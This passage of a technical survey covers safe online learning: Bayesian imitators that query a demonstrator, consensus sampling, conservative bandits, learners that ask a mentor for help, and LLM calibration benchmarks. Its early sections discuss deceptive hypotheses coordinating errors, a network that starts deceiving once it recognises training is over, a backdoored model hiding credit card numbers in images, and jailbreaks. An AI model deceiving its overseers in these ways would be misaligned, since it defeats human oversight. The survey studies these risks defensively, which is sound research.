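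The number of queries depends on when deceptive hypotheses err. Cohen expected many of them to err together, because they would have much more to gain at some moments than at others. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the demonstrator's patience, which would help the hypotheses that err last but not those that err first. Christiano countered that a billion competent deceivers would spread over the billion best opportunities if the learner could query at only some of them. Cohen replied that the learner doesn't choose its queries in advance. As long as the truth is in the top set, any attempt to deceive triggers a query at that moment.

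This reply is correct for the imitator as defined. If α is small enough, no number of deceptive hypotheses can make the imitator unsafe; they can only make it query the operator more often. But an operator who tires of answering and raises α to reduce the queries gives up the guarantee. Neither side could measure ε or δ for a real system, so they still disagreed about how many queries it would need.

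### Missing truths and single networks

All these results assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Cohen thought this assumption was easier to satisfy for imitation than for modeling the whole world, because the imitator can in principle be bigger than the person it imitates. The paper is more cautious and concedes that a computational model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator.

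A small difference in fit can break the guarantee. Suppose no hypothesis is exactly right, and a deceptive one fits the demonstrator slightly better than the best honest one, gaining an average of 0.01 nats per query. If the two start with equal weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the honest hypothesis drops out of the top set after about 3,200 queries. If the hypotheses left in the set are all deceptive and agree on a catastrophic action, the imitator takes it without asking. Theorem 2 rules out such a drop only for a hypothesis that is exactly right.

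Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that nobody trains neural networks by tracking the probabilities of a huge list of hypotheses. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a single network to reduce its errors. Hubinger argued that if this resembles Bayesian reasoning at all, it resembles picking the most probable hypothesis, and that extracting the next most probable ones to check for agreement looks very difficult. Training several networks from different random starting points may not help either, because they tend to behave alike. Another commenter also warned that every network in such an ensemble might share the same flaw.

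Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian reasoning well enough to learn from a similar amount of data, and suggested training a network in artificial worlds where it is rewarded for abstaining when it isn't sure. Hubinger doubted that this would work for a system with access to real data, because such a system could recognize when training was over and start to deceive. Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

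### Consensus sampling

If several trained models are available, a system can check whether they agree without a prior or a list of hypotheses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for k models of which at least s are safe, although nobody knows which. The method requires the ability to sample outputs from each model and calculate the probability that each model assigns to any output.

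The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It then accepts y with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities that the models give to } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If the algorithm rejects an output y, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. The unsafe model gives a dangerous output a probability of 90%, and each safe model gives it 0.1%. The two smallest probabilities average 0.1% and all three average about 30%, so the algorithm accepts this output about once in every 300 times it comes up.

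The chance of both drawing and accepting y in a given round is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't be more than the average over the s safe models, whatever the others do. Adding up R rounds gives the guarantee that, for any set of unsafe outputs,

$$P(\text{unsafe output})\;\le\;R\times(\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to define what counts as unsafe. It is useful when safe models almost never produce the unsafe output. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on the same work, Kalai says it might help with hidden vulnerabilities in code, for example. But if a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) has a 5% chance of working on each model, multiplying that risk by 10 leaves almost no protection.

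How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two safe models, the overlap Δ is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm abstains with probability at most (1 − Δ/2)ᴿ. If Δ is 0.2, this limit is 35% for R = 10 and about 1% for R = 44, but with R = 44 the algorithm's risk can be up to 44 times that of the safe models. The general version of the limit requires more than half of the models to be safe.

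Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three image sources. Two were the same ordinary image model, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Since the two safe sources overlap completely, the theory predicts that the algorithm abstains with probability 1/2ᴿ.

| R | Predicted abstention rate | Observed rate, 30 prompts | Images with a hidden number |
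|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% | 0 |

The experiment confirms that the method works as designed when the safe models are identical. Real models trained by different teams may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer. The algorithm would then almost always abstain, even if every model were safe. The method is more promising for short or tightly constrained answers, and for yes-or-no decisions overlap is the same as agreement.

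Like the Bayesian learners, consensus sampling fails if the models it relies on share a flaw. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to put the same one in more than k − s models, which may be hard, but some jailbreaks already work on many different models. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that an output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or 2.3 bits for R = 4, but an adversary could leak the 67 bits of a credit card number over 29 or more outputs.

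Because the models don't learn from an abstention, the same prompt can cause one every time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to answer more often. In one version, the algorithm stores rejected outputs, and after R rejections it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them. It chooses from those that came closest to acceptance and favors outputs to which the most confident models give a high probability. If the models have no outputs in common, this can return an output that only one model would produce, and that model may be the unsafe one.

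## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A limit on the number of mistakes is reassuring only if no single mistake does too much harm. Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. One earns 1 unit per round for as long as the learner keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, where every action earns 0 forever. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses this example to show that no learner can guarantee good results in every environment without further assumptions, because the learner can find out where an action leads only by trying it.

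A learner that believes in the wrong action makes exactly one mistake, because all actions are equally good once it is in the trap. Over a million rounds, it loses about a million units from that one mistake. The degree of overconfidence hardly matters, since a credence of 51% in the wrong action leads to the same loss as one of 99.9999%.

### A budget for exploration

If no single round can cost much, a learner can limit its losses by comparing itself with something that already works. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. The current design is the baseline, with a known average reward of μ₀ per round. If α is the permitted shortfall (here 0.1), the learner must keep the following budget at or above zero after every round t:

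$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{(s)}-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where μ₍ₛ₎ is the average reward of the option it chose in round s.

Each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, which is 0.05 units if α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. A round of the worst possible option, which gives no reward, removes 0.45 units, so it takes nine rounds of the baseline to offset it.

The learner doesn't know the new options' average rewards, so it values each one at the lowest average consistent with the data. An untried option therefore counts as worthless. This is very cautious. With four alternatives and an error probability of one in 10,000, the learner needs about 140 tries under the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas to establish that an option with an average reward of 0.6 has an average above zero. But because the budget depends on data, not credences, a strong belief in a bad option can't override it.

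How much regret this protection adds depends on how the learner builds up its budget. The naive method is to play the baseline until the budget covers any loss that later exploration could cause, and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues instead explore whenever the budget is large enough and return to the baseline when it runs low. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regrets for K alternatives and n rounds are as follows.

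| Method | Regret | With K = 4, n = 1 million, α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | √(Kn) | 2,000 |
| Build the whole budget first | √(Kn) / (αμ₀) | 40,000 |
| Alternate | √(Kn) + K / (αμ₀) | 2,080 |

The extra reward lost by alternating hardly grows with the number of rounds, and Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the learner must earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward in every round, so it can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a risky test.

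A safety rule can also cause unlimited mistakes. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that show a user two options and find out only which one the user prefers. Deb and colleagues prove that an earlier safety test, carried over unchanged, can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner is given the baseline's exact value. Comparisons reveal only the differences between options, so the learner may never be able to establish that it has room to explore safely. If it falls back on showing the baseline against itself, it learns nothing, because the user's choice is a coin flip. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with the option that would teach the learner most. They count a pair as safe if its better option is good enough, so the learner can keep learning without breaking the safety rule.

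All these budgets rely on a limit to the loss from a single round, because no budget can cover an unlimited loss. If one try could lose the company in the example 1,000 units, it would need about 20,000 rounds of the baseline to cover that loss.

### When testing makes the worst moment worse

Agents that never test a false belief can benefit from forced exploration, but exploration can do harm when the worst single moment matters more than the total. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, analyzes a controller that tries to keep a quantity x at zero, such as a machine's deviation from its correct position. The deviation changes according to

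$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where u is the controller's correction and w is an outside disturbance of size at most 1. The controller doesn't know a, only that it lies between −Δ and Δ.

Ho proves that the best possible controller can keep the largest deviation down to 1 + Δ, but no lower. Suppose Δ is 5, so that this limit is 6. The first disturbance moves x from 0 to 1, which gives no information about a because a has only been multiplied by zero so far. The controller's best guess is then that a is 0, and if a is really 5, the deviation can jump to 5 + 1 = 6. A jump of that size reveals a exactly, so the controller can avoid another one.

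A controller that starts with a deliberate test of size 1 can do worse. Its largest deviation rises to 11, because the unknown a multiplies the effect of the test before the controller can learn from it. A controller that tests for a while and then freezes its estimate also risks a deviation of at least 11. If its tests are never larger than the disturbances, the deviation has no limit, because an adversary can use the disturbances to cancel every test. If the controller learns nothing and freezes its estimate at 0 when a is 5, the deviation can grow from 1 to 6, 31, 156 and so on forever. Freezing an estimate amounts to giving it a credence of 1, so even the evidence from these huge deviations doesn't change it.

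Ho also proves that a guarantee of low regret does not limit the largest deviation. The exact results cover only a single quantity that the controller can correct freely, and Ho doesn't claim that exploration is always harmful. The best controller also relies on recovering from its one large error, which a learner in a trap cannot do.

### An adviser who avoids the traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can hand any round over to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The adviser does not have to be an expert. If every action is safe, an adviser who acts at random meets both assumptions.

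Each of the learner's hypotheses describes both the world and the adviser. At regular intervals, the learner picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. But it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers, because such an action is safe whichever hypothesis is true. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

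In the two-action example, a different action is safe under each hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The adviser takes the safe action, which it would never take under the other hypothesis, so the learner needs only one delegation to identify the true hypothesis. This works however confident the learner is in the wrong hypothesis, as long as it still considers the true one.

Kosoy's learner discounts future rewards. If its effective horizon is a million rounds, its regret is on the order of 32,000 and it delegates on the order of 32 times. These figures leave out factors that grow at least as fast as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, that power alone is a billion, so the result is useful only for short lists of hypotheses.

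Extreme confidence can still make this learner fail, because it permanently discards any hypothesis whose credence falls below a threshold, which is on the order of 3% for a horizon of a million rounds. Kosoy's theorem assumes that all hypotheses start with equal credence, and it accounts for the risk that bad luck eliminates the true one. If a designer instead gave the true hypothesis an initial credence of 1%, the learner could discard it before reaching the choice between the two actions. It would then fall into the trap without asking, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would still have given the true hypothesis some credence.

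### The chance of getting through every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe a learner that needs no prior and no list of possible worlds. In each round t it sees a case xₜ, which consists of n numerical features, and takes an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product

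$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Small risks add up over many rounds because the chances of getting through each round safely multiply. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. Here, total regret has to shrink to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to do so.

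The learner never sees its payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback comes from a mentor, who follows a fixed policy that need not be perfect. When the learner asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in that case, and that action determines the payoff. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the learner's, so the guarantee only limits how much worse the learner does than the mentor.

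The learner also needs a reason to think that an answer about one case applies to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two cases x and x′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Applying the mentor's answer for case x′ to case x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two cases. If L is 1 and the cases are 0.001 apart, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

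### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with this assumption, a catastrophe can be almost certain if the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the numbers from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the learner can't learn about one section by asking about another.

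Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds with cases drawn at random, and L is 1. The wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 risk. If the learner asks 1,000 times, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of getting through all million rounds is at most about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Asking 10,000 times could show the learner the right action in every section, but the adversary can always use more sections than the learner has queries.

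The learner therefore also needs to know something about the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known set with finite Littlestone dimension. The set may instead have finite VC dimension if the cases are "smooth", meaning that an adversary can choose the distribution of each case but can't concentrate it too much on any small region. These are the standard conditions under which learning is possible when no mistake is fatal.

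### Asking when a case is far from earlier ones

The learner runs a version of Hedge, which picks one of the mentor's possible policies at random according to their weights. In randomly chosen rounds, the learner asks the mentor for help and updates the weights. In the other rounds, Hedge proposes an action. The learner then looks at earlier cases in which it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If the most similar of these is still too different from the current case, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

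Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. With one feature and a million rounds, the permitted distance is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Hedge makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, for a total of at most 0.01 × L. With a billion rounds, there may be 1,000 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.000001 × L, for a total of at most 0.001 × L. As the number of rounds increases, the limit on the total harm shrinks to zero, even though the limit on the number of mistakes grows indefinitely.

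In general, the regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring other factors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a more general method, for which the regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of queries is on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows these powers for a million rounds.

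| Features, n | Regret, 2024 method | Queries, 2024 method | Regret, 2025 method | Queries, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

With ten features, the learner asks for help in more than half the rounds, and the guarantee is still nearly useless. Reducing the 2024 method's regret factor to 0.01 would require a T of 10⁴². This is because the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The 2025 paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggests that collecting a set of examples in advance could help.

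The same paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in a world with traps. If the learner's total added risk is r, its expected loss in rewards compared with the mentor is at most about r × T. When r shrinks to zero, this loss grows more slowly than T. Kosoy's learner can outperform its adviser, but only in a world with finitely many states and a short list of hypotheses. The later learner only matches its mentor, but it can handle infinitely many states, even if it never sees the same one twice.

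Local generalization can't simply be dropped. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, however similar the case is to an earlier one, the learner must avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general without constant queries, even for smooth cases and policies with a finite VC dimension.

### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers a learner that has no mentor to ask. It already has a policy for familiar cases, and in each new case it must either commit to that policy or abstain. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The case at the origin is completely familiar, and committing there is profitable. The reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases.

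Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that here a single try can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose L is 1, committing earns 1 minus the distance from the origin, and a case lies further away than R with probability 1/R, for any R above 1. The loss exceeds 1,000 about once in 1,000 tries and exceeds a million about once in a million. Every actual loss is finite, but large losses are common enough to make the average infinite. A single mistake can therefore have this effect even in the first round, with no false belief to overcome.

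Caution can't always solve the problem either. Suppose there are T rounds and every case lies at distance T from the origin. Committing might earn 1 unit every time, or it might lose T − 1. With 1,000 rounds, a learner that never commits may forgo 1,000 units, and one that tries once may lose 999. The worst-case regret grows in proportion to T whether or not the learner commits.

For cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that learns by trial only inside a ball around the origin and always abstains outside it. The ball's radius is ln T, where T is the number of rounds. The algorithm divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8, so the loss from a mistake inside the ball can't be much more than 13.8 × L. As T grows, the ball expands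 and the algorithm accepts larger losses, because it has more rounds to make up for them.

The expected regret is on the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,P(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T),$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. In the example with probability 1/R, the learner abstains in about 7% of a million rounds because the cases are too far away. Both terms grow more slowly than T, but slowly enough to matter only in very long runs. Even with one feature, T^(2/3) × (ln T)² is about 1.9 million when T is a million, so the bound is larger than the number of rounds.

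Conservative bandits rely on a known limit to the harm in each round. This learner instead relies on a known limit to how quickly harm can increase with distance, and on a known noise level.

### If the learner mistakes the unfamiliar for the familiar

Both distance-based methods assume that the learner can accurately measure how far a new case is from those it knows. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The Bayesian imitator instead recognizes a doubtful case when its hypotheses disagree, which works only if one of them is true, a requirement the distance-based methods avoid.

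Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The two usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those widths, a learner that compared only width would wrongly treat the spots as nearly identical. They reply that a better description of the cases would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only the correct distances, not the full description. But someone still has to supply those distances, and if they are wrong, the learner can't discover this from the distances themselves.

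Suppose the 2024 learner, with one feature and a million planned rounds, is wrongly sure that a new kind of case is familiar. Distance from earlier cases no longer prompts it to ask the mentor, so the mentor can correct it only through random queries, which the learner makes in about 10% of rounds. If every new case is of this kind and each wrong action has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 47% chance that a catastrophe comes before the first random query. Even if the query comes first, one answer may not change the learner's policy.

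The learner without a mentor does see the result of each commitment. If it judges a case to be at distance 5 when the distance is really 1,000, it commits and may lose nearly 1,000 × L. After that loss it will usually abstain in the same cube, but this is too late if the loss is irreparable. In both cases, the learner would have been cautious if it had recognized the danger, but that doesn't help.

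Existing detectors can fail in this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors check only whether an input produces unusual features in a neural network or an unconfident prediction. The first check fails if the network never learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input. For example, a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may have no feature that separates a fox from both. The second check fails if the network is confidently wrong about the input. The best way to measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, which designers usually don't know in advance.

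The problem is harder for large models, because their users typically don't know what was in the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the model itself then has to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Whether it asks for help depends on whether its confidence falls on those inputs.

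## How well large models know when they are wrong

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers measure its confidence in an answer by looking at the probabilities it gives to the answer's words, or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. Software can then use this measure to decide whether to answer, ask a person or stay silent. Studies from 2026 find that these confidence scores usually help somewhat in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they are often too high and tend to overstate accuracy most on hard questions.

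### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\big|,$$

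where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average.

A low ECE can be misleading. As Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*, a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer looks well calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

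The Brier score and log loss judge each answer separately. If p is the confidence in an answer, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are the averages of

$$(p-c)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p).$$

Squared error and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Lower is better for both. They differ most on wrong answers given with extreme confidence. A wrong answer at 100% confidence adds 1 to the sum of squared errors but makes the log loss infinite.

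Another measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models each answer a million questions and get 90% of them right. The first assigns 99% confidence to every answer, and the second assigns 90%. The third assigns 99% to 800,000 answers and 54% to the other 200,000, and its accuracy in each group exactly matches its confidence.

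| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.5 |
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| 99% or 54% | 0 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 0.9 |

### Why calibration is not a mistake bound

All three models make 100,000 mistakes. A user who trusted the first model's stated confidence would expect 10,000. Suppose the user has each model abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. This rule prevents none of the first model's mistakes, because that model gives every answer with 99% confidence. It stops the second model from answering at all. It prevents 92,000 of the third model's mistakes but also withholds 108,000 of its right answers.

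Calibration lets a user estimate how many mistakes a model will make, but it doesn't limit that number. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time will make about 100,000 mistakes in its next million answers.

An ordinary Bayesian learner would at least correct its confidence. The first model makes the same error as the pump operator who expected a failure rate of 1% when the true rate was 10%. Its log loss exceeds the second model's by 0.1445 nats per answer, which equals the average daily evidence that eventually changed the operator's mind.

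A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. A user may get it to revise an answer within a conversation without changing the weights. A million answers provide about 144,500 nats of evidence against the first model's stated confidence, but it will still report 99% confidence on the next question. Until its developer retrains or replaces it, the number of mistakes it makes will grow in proportion to its use.

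### Distribution shift and preference training

The number of mistakes also depends on the questions, which change after training. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it later receives. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under such a shift, even where a model keeps part of its accuracy.

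By 2023 researchers had identified preference training as another cause of poor calibration in language models. After training a model to predict text, developers adjust it toward answers that people prefer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that models are often reasonably calibrated before this adjustment and frequently overconfident after it. This may be because people prefer answers that sound sure. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference training harmed the calibration of the model's word probabilities, but that the confidence the model stated when asked was usually better calibrated.

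Since then, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding right answers to problems that a program can check. This reward doesn't train a model to state low confidence when it is unsure. Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) this way on math problems, then gave it SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. It got 5% right, with an ECE of 0.942, which implies an average stated confidence of about 99%. It was already badly overconfident before this training, with an ECE of 0.887.

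Reasoning doesn't always make confidence worse, though. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. But the paper also cites a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

### Hard questions and easy ones

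In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions after publishing their analysis plan. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

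These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death and gives the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for any guess, so luck doesn't affect the score. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%.

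People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes too little with difficulty. Someone who says 80% about everything is overconfident on a test where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 95% right. Claude Haiku 3 came close to doing this on LifeEval, where its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

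The effect makes average calibration a poor guide to safety. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the two errors can cancel in the average. The model then appears well calibrated even though its confidence is too high on the hard questions, where it makes most of its mistakes.

*ConfidenceBench* found large differences between models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, and some of them, such as what color a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day, can be answered only by someone who was there. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1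 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

### Frontier models on harder tasks

More recent models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering, in one condition with clean evidence and in the other with buried evidence. Across both conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 241 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in these answers was about 98%, which implies about four mistakes, but it made 43. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident on buried evidence.

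These results are a real example of the abstention rule that catches few mistakes. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong. A rule to abstain below 90% would have prevented those four mistakes but missed 22 others.

The gap was even larger in a study of open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance of settling each one. They excluded 13 that were unclear, flawed or already solved. The model then worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks and solved nine, with proofs formalized in the Lean proof checker.

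| Stated chance | Problems | Solutions expected | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time. One common cause was treating a promising reduction of the problem as nearly a proof. The model reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

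Part of the gap comes from how the list was made. A model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it has overrated, so its forecasts for a random list might be less inflated. The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The ranking could therefore help someone with a limited budget choose which problems to try first, even though the percentages were too high.

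A model's confidence can even fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, on biomedical questions that were far harder than the ones used for comparison. Adjusting the confidence scores does not help in that case, because right and wrong answers receive similar scores.

### Does better calibration carry over to new questions?

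The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the constant using questions with known answers, and it works well on similar questions. Jin and colleagues tested this method on four preference-trained models with multiple-choice exams.

| Model | ECE, no scaling | ECE, constant fitted to similar exams | ECE, constant fitted to general questions |
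|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

For two of the four models, using a constant fitted to the wrong kind of question was worse than using no constant. Jin and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to spread its probabilities more widely while still fitting the training data. This lowered the ECE of all four models on the exams without using any exam questions, but it also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

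Several other methods from 2026 also improve calibration on unfamiliar questions. The table compares the ECE with and without each one.

| Method | Shift | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER (7 billion parameters) | Math to graduate-level science | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| | Math to trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| | Math to SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 |
| Early-uncertainty anchoring | Easy to hard science questions | 0.183 | 0.093 |
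| | Science to common sense | 0.254 | 0.125 |
| Binary agreement | Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| | Between sets of math problems | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| | Between sets of factual questions | 0.290 | 0.157 |

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before it starts to reason, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. On math problems like those used in training, the final estimate had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028. On SimpleQA, the error was ten times as large. The model was right 5% of the time but still stated an average confidence of about 35%, down from about 77% before training.

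Finlay and colleagues also found that a low ECE on one test can disappear on another. Another training method gave their larger model an ECE of 0.023 on math, with an AUROC of 0.508. The model stated nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers, like the second model in the example of a million questions. On SimpleQA, its ECE rose to 0.756.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models are best calibrated early in training, and that further training makes them slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Its method, early-uncertainty anchoring, keeps a copy of the early model and penalizes the final model for departing too far from the copy's probabilities. This halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on the common-sense questions without reducing accuracy, but accuracy on the harder science questions fell by about two points.

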